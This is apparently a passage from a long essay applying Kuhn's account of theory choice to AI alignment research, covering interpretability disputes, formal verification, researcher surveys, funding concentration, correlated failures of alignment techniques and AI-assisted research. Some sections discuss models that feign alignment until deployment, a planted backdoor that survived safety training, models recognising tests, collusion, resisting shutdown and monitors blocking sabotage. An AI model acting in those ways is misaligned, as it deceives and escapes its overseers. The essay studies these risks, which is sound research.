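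Gao also thinks that ambitious work is making progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information around the network. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be easier to interpret.

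Both sides value simplicity but mean different things by it. The DeepMind team wants simple methods, which are quick to try, while Gao wants simple explanations and is willing to train a special model to get them. Astronomers disagreed in much the same way about whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's.

They also disagree about how to measure success. The DeepMind team wants to judge all work, including ambitious work, by its results on practical tasks. Gao would use increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is complete and correct, and says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones. Gao sees this as evidence of how much room there is for progress, but a pragmatist might reasonably ask whether a technique needs to score above zero to be useful.

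Orgad, Barez and colleagues take a position close to DeepMind's in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They argue that the field mainly lacks criteria for evaluating its work, and propose judging results by whether they enable concrete decisions outside interpretability. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that this standard drives out the standard of understanding the model. If interpretability methods have to beat simple methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives is whatever beats them, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

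The DeepMind team is unusual in listing the beliefs its approach depends on. It wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, arrived in two to five years. But it would still want quick feedback if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks research progresses faster with feedback. The dispute would therefore continue even if the team changed its forecast of AI progress.

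Part of the dispute is still factual. One commenter on Gao's post argued that no person could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much of the world's detail. Another worry was that methods which use a model's internal signals can lead the model to hide what they detect. A supporter of ambitious work replied that full understanding might hold up better, and thought the work could make progress with ten years of effort and a lot of help from AI. If someone fully explained a large model next year, or found a practical method that models couldn't evade, many of these people would presumably change their minds.

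Researchers with similar aims also differ in how soon they want a practical test. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, whose work the DeepMind statement praises, finds such tests useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. In one project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring the question "What is the Assistant?" before they had anything testable. The DeepMind team thinks this approach suits people who examine new models first, since they are likely to find something interesting wherever they look. Apparent differences in standards can therefore come from differences in working conditions.

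*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests satisfying both camps by training AI assistants on tasks that require them to understand a network, such as predicting its behavior from its internal activity. Success would be measurable, as the pragmatists want, and the assistants would have a reason to learn the network's whole structure. Gao's side might still object if the assistants understood the network but no person did.

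### Formal guarantees, or measured behavior

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different kind of standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). On their approach, a developer needs three things:

- a world model, which describes what would happen as a result of the AI system's outputs
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen
- a verifier, which checks the outputs against the specification, using the world model, and gives a guarantee or a limit on the risk

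A proof can cover every situation its model allows for, whereas testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes work on such proofs among its priorities.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replies that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, so his objection probably doesn't come from a dislike of rigor. Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about physical machines would already be worth a lot of money, so there should be examples if they were practical, but drones, for instance, don't come with proofs that they can't crash.

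Nora Ammann, who works on a British government program in this area, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model doesn't have to be exact to be trustworthy. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. A monitor can also switch to a more cautious backup system when it detects a result that the model rules out. Ammann thinks the approach doesn't suit chatbots but could work for electrical grids and supply chains.

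Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann disagree sharply about how hard it is to prove safety in biology. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a piece of DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks a developer could rule out infection by a virus by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would wrongly forbid some useful gene therapies, but it would still guarantee that any virus it allowed could not infect people.

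In Kuhn's terms, the critics care mostly about accuracy, meaning how well the model fits the world. The defenders are willing to accept a vaguer model and lose some benefits in exchange for a guarantee with wide scope. Neither side says it would accept a proof from a false model, and *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes mathematically how a policy could pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the model were wrong. So the two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether people can build good enough models, which is a question of fact.

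Evidence has already settled part of the disagreement over formal verification. One of its early defenders, replying to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, predicted that AI systems would soon become much better at mathematics and make verification practical. The British program Safeguarded AI had planned to fund specialized AI with the necessary skills. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the program would no longer do so, because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of these skills anyway.

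Dickson had conceded that AI would help with proofs, but thought modeling and specification were harder. That objection is holding up better. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that systems for translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. Checking an AI agent while it runs was the only approach with demonstrated use in real products, and it gives guarantees only for the next step or few steps. In one study, blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

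The program's managers changed their plans but still want mathematical guarantees. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that they came to think international agreement on using verified gatekeepers was less likely, and turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. This fits the idea that a standard can outlast the forecasts that first supported it, but it isn't a hard test, because faster progress in AI made proofs easier to produce. A harder test would be whether they kept the standard if AI systems got no better at building world models.

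Some of the argument is also about exaggeration. The two researchers' positions are closer than the title of Hatfield-Dodds's talk suggests. He says he likes formal verification and wants it in the field's portfolio, and Ammann says it should complement other methods.

### What the surveys asked

Published arguments come from unusually committed people and may not represent everyone else's views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with experts, points out that many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. Its interviewer asked how ideas fit into the broad strategy of AI safety and avoided the details of technical concepts.

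*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Respondents rated interpretability and evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, as the most promising research directions, and theoretical approaches, including provably safe designs, as the least promising. But they generally didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that its current approaches covered the plausible options well.

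Berg and colleagues suspect that the popular directions attract researchers because they offer quicker and more measurable progress. That would mean speed and measurability are among researchers' criteria, but Berg and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Their company also favors neglected approaches, so it has some interest in this explanation.

The respondents also predicted how the community as a whole would answer. They were good at predicting which research directions others found promising, but worse at predicting others' forecasts. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. Researchers who know which directions their colleagues prefer but are wrong about their forecasts could easily misjudge why they disagree. Respondents also generally rejected the view that nobody should do alignment research that might advance AI capabilities, so probably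 only a minority worried about dangerous fruitfulness.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to asking about separate criteria. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 did so. For each area, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance), and that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress (tractability). O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings. Practical evaluation and monitoring ranked higher than theory.

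Multiplying the importance and tractability ratings gives a formula for ranking research areas, of the kind Kuhn said nobody had found for ranking theories. It puts an area rated 3.5 for both (12.25) above one rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability (10). Someone who cares mostly about importance would reverse that order. The two-year limit also favors some kinds of work. Respondents rated several areas, including work on deeply understanding AI models, as highly important but not tractable within two years.

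The survey can't show how much individual researchers' standards differ, because respondents mostly rated areas they knew well, so different people rated different areas. The top-ranked area had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

None of these surveys directly measured how researchers weigh criteria such as accuracy on present systems and scope over future ones. A survey could do this by asking each person to rate the same approaches twice, first assuming that future AI systems will closely resemble today's and then assuming that they won't. If researchers who normally disagree gave similar ratings under each assumption, their disagreement would be mostly about what future systems will be like. Large differences under the same assumption would be better evidence that their criteria differ, although those differences could also come from different beliefs about how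 research makes progress.

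## Whether differing standards spread the risk in alignment research

Alignment researchers back different approaches, sometimes because their standards differ and often because their forecasts do. On Kuhn's argument, this disagreement should protect the field if any one approach fails. But Kuhn was writing about scientists who choose their own theories and can return to a rival if the choice turns out badly. His argument carries over to alignment research only if four conditions hold:

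1. Researchers work on whatever they judge most promising.
2. Their effort does in fact spread over several approaches.
3. The approaches don't all fail together.
4. A failed approach costs only the effort that went into it.

### Who chooses the topic

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on" (quoted in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, 2025). That may well be true of senior researchers with several job offers, but others have to choose from what employers and funders will pay for.

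Large AI companies fund quite a wide range of safety research. Arb Research, a research consultancy, lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, on subjects from interpretability to the welfare of AI models, and seven at Google DeepMind. It could find no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. Safety teams make up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of the five companies it compared. Inside a company, a manager's judgment can replace the separate judgments of many researchers. In 2025, DeepMind's whole interpretability team moved to pragmatic methods at once.

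Foundations have similar influence over researchers outside the companies. Arb Research names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a funder of at least eighteen research agendas. Ten foundations with different criteria would spread their money across approaches without planning to, much as Kuhn's scientists spread their effort, but a single foundation has to decide to do so. Coefficient Giving apparently has decided to, since it funds both practical work on lie detectors and Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents. But if its staff underrate an approach, researchers who favor it have fewer places to get funding.

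Governments have recently tried to bring researchers from other fields into alignment. The Alignment Project, a British fund, opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, the government welcomed researchers from fields whose members may never have considered alignment. Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026) reports over 800 applications and winners in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

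The fund's terms give applicants a wide choice of projects. A project has to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or how to design systems that don't attempt them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. But a grant fixes what people work on for some time. One grant pays for five researchers to spend two years studying whether models can detect that someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

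Which projects are funded matters more than how broad the call is. Fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded, so reviewers who all preferred the same kind of work could have turned a varied pool of applications into a uniform set of grants. The mix of fields among the winners suggests that this didn't happen, although a mathematician and an economist can still rely on the same assumption about AI.

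Some funders choose the subjects first and look for variety within them. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies support, gave more than $5 million to eleven recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes their approaches as diverse, but the fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. A researcher whose unusual standards led to another subject had nothing to apply for. The priorities in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) are so broad, ranging from testing single systems to assessing the risk of losing control of AI, that they hardly steer anyone.

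Variety is also hard to produce on purpose. In 2022, Adam Shimi of the AI company Conjecture ran a program called Refine for new theoretical researchers. Shimi thought that no existing approach looked like a full solution, and that newcomers absorbed their mentors' assumptions along with their advice. Refine was supposed to produce people with "their own radically different agendas". By the standard set out in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), it succeeded with none of its five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. One was still developing an idea, one had turned to building up the field, and one wanted more training first.

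Five people are too few to show that such programs can't work. The retrospective puts some of the blame on recruitment. Conjecture had advertised on websites and in chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which many alignment researchers already come from, so it had little chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. If the applicants have all read the same arguments, they may reach similar judgments even in a program that encourages them to think independently.

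So individual judgment probably decides less in alignment research than it did in Kuhn's examples. The field may still spread its risk well, because a foundation that deliberately backs rival approaches spreads risk as well as a disagreement between scientists does. But the division of researchers among approaches then depends on a fairly small number of people who run teams and award grants.

### How many people work on each approach

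Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the most detailed recent count of who works on what. It covers the year to the end of November 2025 and divides the field into research agendas, though not by a single criterion. According to its methods section, researchers might belong to the same agenda because they use similar methods, have similar aims or follow the same leaders. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of them.

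The table gives their estimates for nine agendas, in full-time researchers or the equivalent.

| Agenda | What it involves | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjusting models by rewarding or correcting their outputs | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Working out how a network computes its answers | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors that run alongside a model | 100 or more |
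| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior | 10–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Proving that outputs meet a safety specification | 10–100 |
| Control | Getting useful work from AI systems that may be working against their users | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Learning from the brain circuits behind social instincts | 1–5 |
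| Learning-theoretic agenda | Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents | 3 |

Alignment research is spread very unevenly over dozens of approaches. The fourteen interpretability agendas have an estimated 380 to 930 researchers in total, and the eight theoretical agendas with estimates have 14 to 73. Some people are counted more than once because they appear under several agendas.

Splitting interpretability, a popular subject, into fourteen agendas also makes the field look more varied than a single entry would. Leaving out whole kinds of work makes it look less varied. The reviewers excluded policy and AI misuse, used only public information, and admit that they mostly found work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. They are likely to have missed people with strange ideas and no publications, who are the kind of people Kuhn's argument is about.

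The lopsidedness also depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. Organizations that specialize in safety employed only about 600 technical researchers in 2025, not many more than the review counts in iterative alignment alone. Most people in iterative alignment are on teams that turn raw models into products, so companies would employ many of them even if nobody worried about catastrophe. If they are excluded, interpretability is by far the largest group.

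Publication counts suggest a somewhat different distribution of work. The reviewers list 44 publications on sparse coding, the search for recognizable concepts in a network's activity, which an estimated 50 to 100 people work on. They list only six on safeguards, which at least as many people work on. At three leading machine-learning conferences, interpretability and alignment training account for nearly half of the safety papers accepted since 2019, while control accounts for only nine of more than two thousand. Companies may keep their work on safeguards private, and many researchers publish online instead of at conferences, so a topic with few papers may still have many researchers.

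An uneven division can be good if some approaches are much more promising than others, but a ratio of 500 to 3 needs strong justification. In Kitcher's first model, if each person closes 1 percent of the remaining gap to a method's full prospects, the method with 500 people would need to be about 140 times as promising as the other. The model assumes that an extra person helps both methods equally, which is doubtful here, and a commercial team also has other work to do. Even so, it's hard to believe that anyone chose this split by comparing the methods' prospects.

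The agendas can also be grouped by the problems they might solve. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* uses a list of thirteen core problems that the alignment researcher David Dalrymple drew up in 2023, and gives the reviewers' best guess about which agendas would help with each. An agenda can count toward several problems:

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations | 29 |
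| A superintelligent system can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| AI systems have reasons to resist shutdown and correction | 6 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| The plans needed to prevent catastrophe may be too complex for humans to understand | 0 |

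The top three problems account for 79 of the 128 matches between agendas and all thirteen problems. Some of the low numbers are less alarming than they look. The race to deploy first is largely a policy problem, and the reviewers left out policy. Also, not everyone accepts Dalrymple's list, and researchers have no reason to work on a problem they think is imaginary.

### Approaches that fail together

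Dividing researchers evenly among approaches still gives little protection if all the approaches fail for the same reason. Suppose two approaches each have a 0.5 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25. If both fail exactly when one shared assumption is false, the chance is 0.5, and the second approach adds no protection.

Most real pairs are presumably somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case both approaches fail. If it is true, each one still fails independently with probability r. Each approach's total chance of failing is then c + (1 − c)r, and the chance that both fail is

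c + (1 − c)r²

If c is 0.3 and each approach still has a 0.5 chance of failing overall, r is about 0.29 and both fail with probability 0.36. Ten such approaches would all fail with probability 0.30, and a hundred would do no better, because adding approaches that share the assumption can't help when it is false.

An approach that is more likely to fail can therefore be a better addition. Suppose a third approach fails with probability 0.7, but for reasons unrelated to why the original two fail. Pairing it with one of them gives a 0.35 chance that both fail, slightly lower than for the original pair. A researcher who considers only which approach is most likely to work would not choose the third.

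Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to seven alignment techniques. They ask which of seven conditions might defeat each one:

- Developers refuse to pay the "safety tax", meaning the extra cost or lost performance that comes with a safer system.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
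- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behavior learned in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

The table shows how many of these conditions threaten each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
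|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity that goes with concepts such as honesty | 2 |
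| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization face the same five threats: capability jumps, early deception, misbehavior that spreads from narrow training, the difficulty of judging work, and unsafe generalization. Dung and Mai explain that all three fit into the way companies already train models. This makes them cheap but also exposes them to the same problems. All three would count as iterative alignment in the broad sense, so the largest group of researchers in Arb Research's table may also be the least diversified.

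Companies have good reasons to prefer techniques that are cheap and fit their existing training, but if everyone gives those criteria a lot of weight, the field ends up with similar techniques that share the same weaknesses. Researchers who care less about cost, or more about what might happen with very different AI systems, are more likely to pick approaches with other weaknesses.

Dung and Mai's results are judgments that they present as exploratory. They count a threat if it has a non-negligible chance of defeating a technique, so a technique with two serious threats could be worse than one with six remote ones. Two techniques that share a threat might also fail at different levels of its severity. Some entries are debatable. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but they warn in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

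There is some experimental evidence that alignment methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever its instructions contain a particular trigger. Three standard methods (human feedback, training on good examples, and training against attempts to provoke bad behavior) could all fail to remove the backdoor. The researchers had planted it, so the experiment doesn't show how often models acquire such tendencies on their own. It does show that three methods together can give much less protection than they would if they failed independently.

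The seven techniques don't protect against the failure of the most basic shared assumption, that dangerous AI will resemble today's language models. According to Arb Research, work on iterative alignment also tends to assume that progress will be smooth, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that they can't easily deceive people without practice. Much interpretability research depends on AI continuing to use the same kind of network. One small theoretical group is trying to describe an AI system's goals in a way that would still apply if the hardware changed, because the current tools for reading and steering networks might not.

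The brain-like agenda hedges against a different possibility, that advanced AI will come from a kind of reinforcement learning nobody has invented yet. Its leading researcher, Steven Byrnes, expects this to happen. Only one to five people work on the agenda. If Byrnes is right, hundreds of researchers on dozens of other agendas could be making the same mistake.

### What a failed bet costs

Chemists who had backed phlogiston could change sides and keep studying the same substances, but an AI developer that relies on a safety method that doesn't work may not get a second chance. Dung and Mai describe one such case, early deception, in which a system pretends to share human goals so that people will deploy it or make it more capable, then causes catastrophic harm once nobody can stop it.

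An obvious reply is that this danger arises in deployment, not in research. The distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it seems to fit this case. Researchers who spend five years on debate and find that it doesn't work have lost that time, but they haven't put anyone in danger. A developer who treats debate as an established safety method takes a much greater risk. Kuhn's argument depends only on what scientists pursue, so it appears to hold.

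The reply is right about much research, but pursuing a technique and accepting it are less separate in alignment than in chemistry. AI companies now use human feedback by default in training, partly because it makes raw models much more useful. Developers therefore rely every day on a technique that researchers are still investigating and that Dung and Mai expect to fail for sufficiently superhuman systems. Better research on such techniques can also hasten the deployment of systems that it can't make safe.

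A safety method can also do harm by hiding problems. A commenter on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* suggested that control research mostly increases the risk of catastrophe because it makes early warnings less likely. If monitors block every small act of sabotage, people may never see an incident alarming enough to make them stop. This is possible, but monitors also record what they block, and a company that reads those records should learn more than one that waits for an accident.

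Variety also gives the field more chances to accept a method that doesn't work. Suppose ten methods don't work, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing its tests by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. In ordinary science, researchers building on that method would eventually discover the mistake, but in alignment they might not discover it until after someone has deployed a powerful system. To bring the chance of at least one false success down to 5 percent, each method's chance of passing by luck would have to be about 0.5 percent.

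The remedy is to demand stricter tests as the number of methods grows, which doesn't require using fewer methods. But stricter tests of the same kind won't help if they share a flaw. For example, models that recognize when they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, could make many bad methods look good at once.

Research that never leads to deployment still uses up time. A geologist who wasted ten years opposing continental drift could spend the next ten working on it, but if dangerous AI systems arrive within five years, an alignment researcher who spends those years on a hopeless approach won't have time to try another. So the fourth condition holds for most alignment research as long as developers keep their standards for relying on a method well above the standards for studying it and researchers have time to switch approaches, but neither seems guaranteed.

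### Using several methods at once

A developer can use several safety methods on the same system, whereas a chemist could not accept both the phlogiston and oxygen theories. This gives alignment research a reason for variety that Kuhn's scientists didn't have. If one method stops 80 percent of dangerous actions and another independently stops 70 percent, using both lets through 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for the better method alone.

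Engineers call this defense in depth. Dung and Mai compare the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. They calculate that ten independent techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, would all fail only once in ten billion cases. If their failures were perfectly correlated, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.1, ten times the risk of relying on a single technique with a 0.01 chance of failing.

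OpenAI lists defense in depth as a core principle of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing AI misuse. Nanda sees interpretability as one layer among several. A company that wants several layers of defense has a reason to fund many teams even if its managers all agree on which method is best.

The best combinations join methods with different weaknesses. Dung and Mai favor combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, while representation engineering doesn't depend on honest debaters or on human judges who can follow the argument. In their analysis, only unsafe generalization clearly threatens both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system, so the combination remains a proposal for research.

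Some methods may not combine. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering can all work on a model that has learned most of its abilities. Debate and iterated amplification are designed for a model that acquires its abilities and its alignment together. Scientist AI needs a different kind of training from the start, though its designers think it could also check the actions of ordinary AI agents. So the methods that are easiest to combine are mostly ones that share weaknesses.

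A method can be useful as a backup even while nobody is using it. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve. For example, if the usual training turns out to produce AI agents that resist shutdown, researchers could switch to a method that trains agents not to resist. Du Toit similarly kept continental drift available by developing the theory while most geologists rejected it. A reserve method helps only if people notice the problem in time and switching doesn't take years.

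Variety increases the risk when each developer relies on a different method. Suppose five companies each deploy a powerful system protected by one method, and each method has an independent 0.1 chance of failing. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If every company used all five methods together, all the protections on a given system would fail only once in 100,000 cases. Differing standards are helpful among researchers but could be disastrous among the companies that choose the final protections.

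Which rewards make sense also depends on whether methods can be combined. Strevens's defense of the priority rule is strongest when a second success adds little. In alignment, a second method that fails in different circumstances might be worth more than an improvement to the first, so a field that rewards only the leading method would discourage useful work.

### More variety or more concentration

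Berg and colleagues' survey suggested that many people in the field want more variety. Arb Research estimates that about fifteen people at Berg's company, AE Studio, are looking for overlooked ideas. But even this search has a standard, since it gives priority to ideas that improve both a model's safety and its abilities. If the field has overlooked an idea that makes models safer but less capable, this search would neglect it too.

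Dung and Mai want variety in how techniques fail, and would often choose a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They suggest large publicly funded projects for Scientist AI, because private companies are unlikely to pay for a system that would probably be less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future. This would increase the field's variety by concentrating a lot of money on one approach, which currently has between one and ten researchers.

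The strongest doubts about variety come from Refine. In the retrospective, Conjecture reports that the program missed its target and questions whether the target was right. Creating new researchers with new agendas leaves the hardest question, what it would take to solve alignment, to the next generation. That could be sensible if there were decades left. With less time, someone who already has a plan may do more good by following it, and Shimi went back to studying why alignment is difficult.

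This argument works well for how one person should spend their time, but less well for the field. Everyone with a plan can follow Shimi's advice, and the field will still be diverse if their plans differ. The argument supports concentration only if people agree about which plan is best, and alignment researchers plainly don't.

A better argument for concentration is that some approaches may need a critical mass of researchers, as in Kitcher's second model, and several of the theoretical agendas have fewer than ten. Having three people on an agenda may be a small commitment that hedges against everyone else being wrong, or three may be too few to finish the work even if they are right. If three are too few, the field would do better to staff a few of the small agendas properly than to keep all of them understaffed.

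It can also make sense to concentrate on a weakness that most approaches share. Unsafe generalization threatens six of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai examined, and more agendas in the Arb Research review might help to solve it than any other problem. Progress on it would improve many approaches at once, so having many researchers work on it may be justified. It would be more worrying if all 29 agendas relied on the same idea about how models generalize, and a count of agendas can't rule that out.

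## What happens to the variation when AI systems do the research

Kuhn traced scientists' different judgments to personality and biography. Copies of an AI model have the same training, which is the closest thing they have to a biography. If many researchers take advice from one model, or a laboratory replaces many researchers with copies of it, the community could unintentionally lose the variation that spreads its risk.

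### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labor. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. According to company figures from November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed without human help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

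These agents mostly carry out research that people have chosen. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that very little of what the agents produce is high-level planning. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The company gives no separate figures for alignment research. It wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes that this system could also work on alignment.

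The cheaper AI labor becomes, the more a community gains by dividing its effort instead of having everyone make the same choice. If each of Kitcher's twenty chemists had 3.1 agents, each as productive as a chemist, the community would have the effort of 82 chemists. The best split, 44 on X-rays and 38 on models, would give a 0.79 chance of success, compared with 0.50 if everyone used X-rays. Dividing the effort would therefore add 0.29, compared with only 0.08 for twenty chemists without agents. Real agents may be much less productive than a chemist, but any large increase in effort has a similar effect.

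### One adviser for a hundred researchers

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulate a community whose members can ask an AI system for advice. As in Michelini and Osorio's simulations, an approach is a set of choices in which the value of each choice depends on other choices (an NK landscape).

In the main simulations, an approach consists of twenty yes-or-no choices (N = 20), and the value of each choice depends on nine others (K = 9). A hundred researchers start with random approaches. Each researcher has the expertise to explore ten of the choices on their own, and the AI can advise on a fixed set of ten. In drug development, for example, an AI might help predict a molecule's properties but not judge whether patients will take their pills.

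Every round, each researcher does one of three things:

- With a probability of 10 percent, they look at the colleagues they are in contact with and copy the most successful one's approach if it is better than their own.
- Otherwise, they may ask the AI for advice, and follow it if it improves their approach.
- If they do neither, they try changing one choice within their own expertise and keep the change if it helps.

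The simplest AI advises everyone to copy the most successful researcher's choices on the ten matters it covers. This can be bad advice for someone whose other ten choices differ from that researcher's. How often that happens depends on how separable the two halves of the problem are. Fazelpour and colleagues measure separability by the share of dependencies that stay within a half. At 0.8, the value of a choice depends on eight choices in its own half, counting itself, and two in the other.

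Uniform advice improved the final result when separability was 0.8 or more, especially if researchers didn't ask for it too often. At 0.7 or less, it helped negligibly at best and did harm when researchers relied on it heavily. The advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25 percent on average.

The advice does harm in two ways. Good early advice can lead everyone to settle on a mediocre approach too soon, as in Zollman's fully connected communities. Advice that doesn't fit a researcher's other choices wastes a round they could have spent exploring. The community then has fewer good approaches to copy.

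Uniform advice worked out worse for communities with broader expertise. It still left a small gain at the end when each researcher could explore only five choices alone, but when each could explore fifteen, it produced early gains that often turned into losses.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. A randomized AI recommends the choices of a random member of the top tenth of the community. A personalized AI recommends the one change, among the ten choices it covers, that would most improve a researcher's whole approach.

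| Advice | When the halves are fully separable | When they are closely connected | Variety of approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps at low to moderate use | Little or no benefit, and harmful at high use | Lower |
| Randomized | Helps even at high use | Little or no benefit, and harmful at high use | Lower |
| Personalized | Helps slightly less than randomized advice | Helps substantially | Maintained or slightly higher at low use |

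Randomizing the AI's advice spreads researchers across different approaches but can't fit the advice to each researcher's other choices. Personalizing it does, but if the AI recommends only one change at a time, a researcher can get stuck on an approach that no single change improves. Personalization worked better when the AI could recommend two changes at once, or when researchers concentrated their own exploration on matters the AI didn't cover.

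The community's average score is a reasonable measure of success here, unlike in Michelini and Osorio's simulations. Nearly every community settled on a single approach within 100 rounds, so its final average is the score of that approach.

The personalized AI has an unrealistic advantage, because it is given each researcher's whole approach and exactly how much every change would help. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse but followed the same pattern. The simulated researchers also recognize bad advice immediately. Real researchers are most likely to want advice on matters they can't judge themselves, so bad advice could set them back by much more than a round.

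Alignment research is probably closer to the connected case. The value of an experiment on today's neural networks depends on whether future AI systems will use similar networks. An AI that recommended the most successful team's methods to everyone would also pass on that team's assumptions about the future.

In Fazelpour and colleagues' model, all the simulated researchers have the same standards, so the model doesn't directly test Kuhn's claim that differences in standards spread a community's risk. An AI that adapted to each researcher's standards might preserve those differences. However, Fazelpour and colleagues warn that personalization can reinforce people's existing beliefs and polarize a community, and their model doesn't include these effects.

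### Human and AI theories compared

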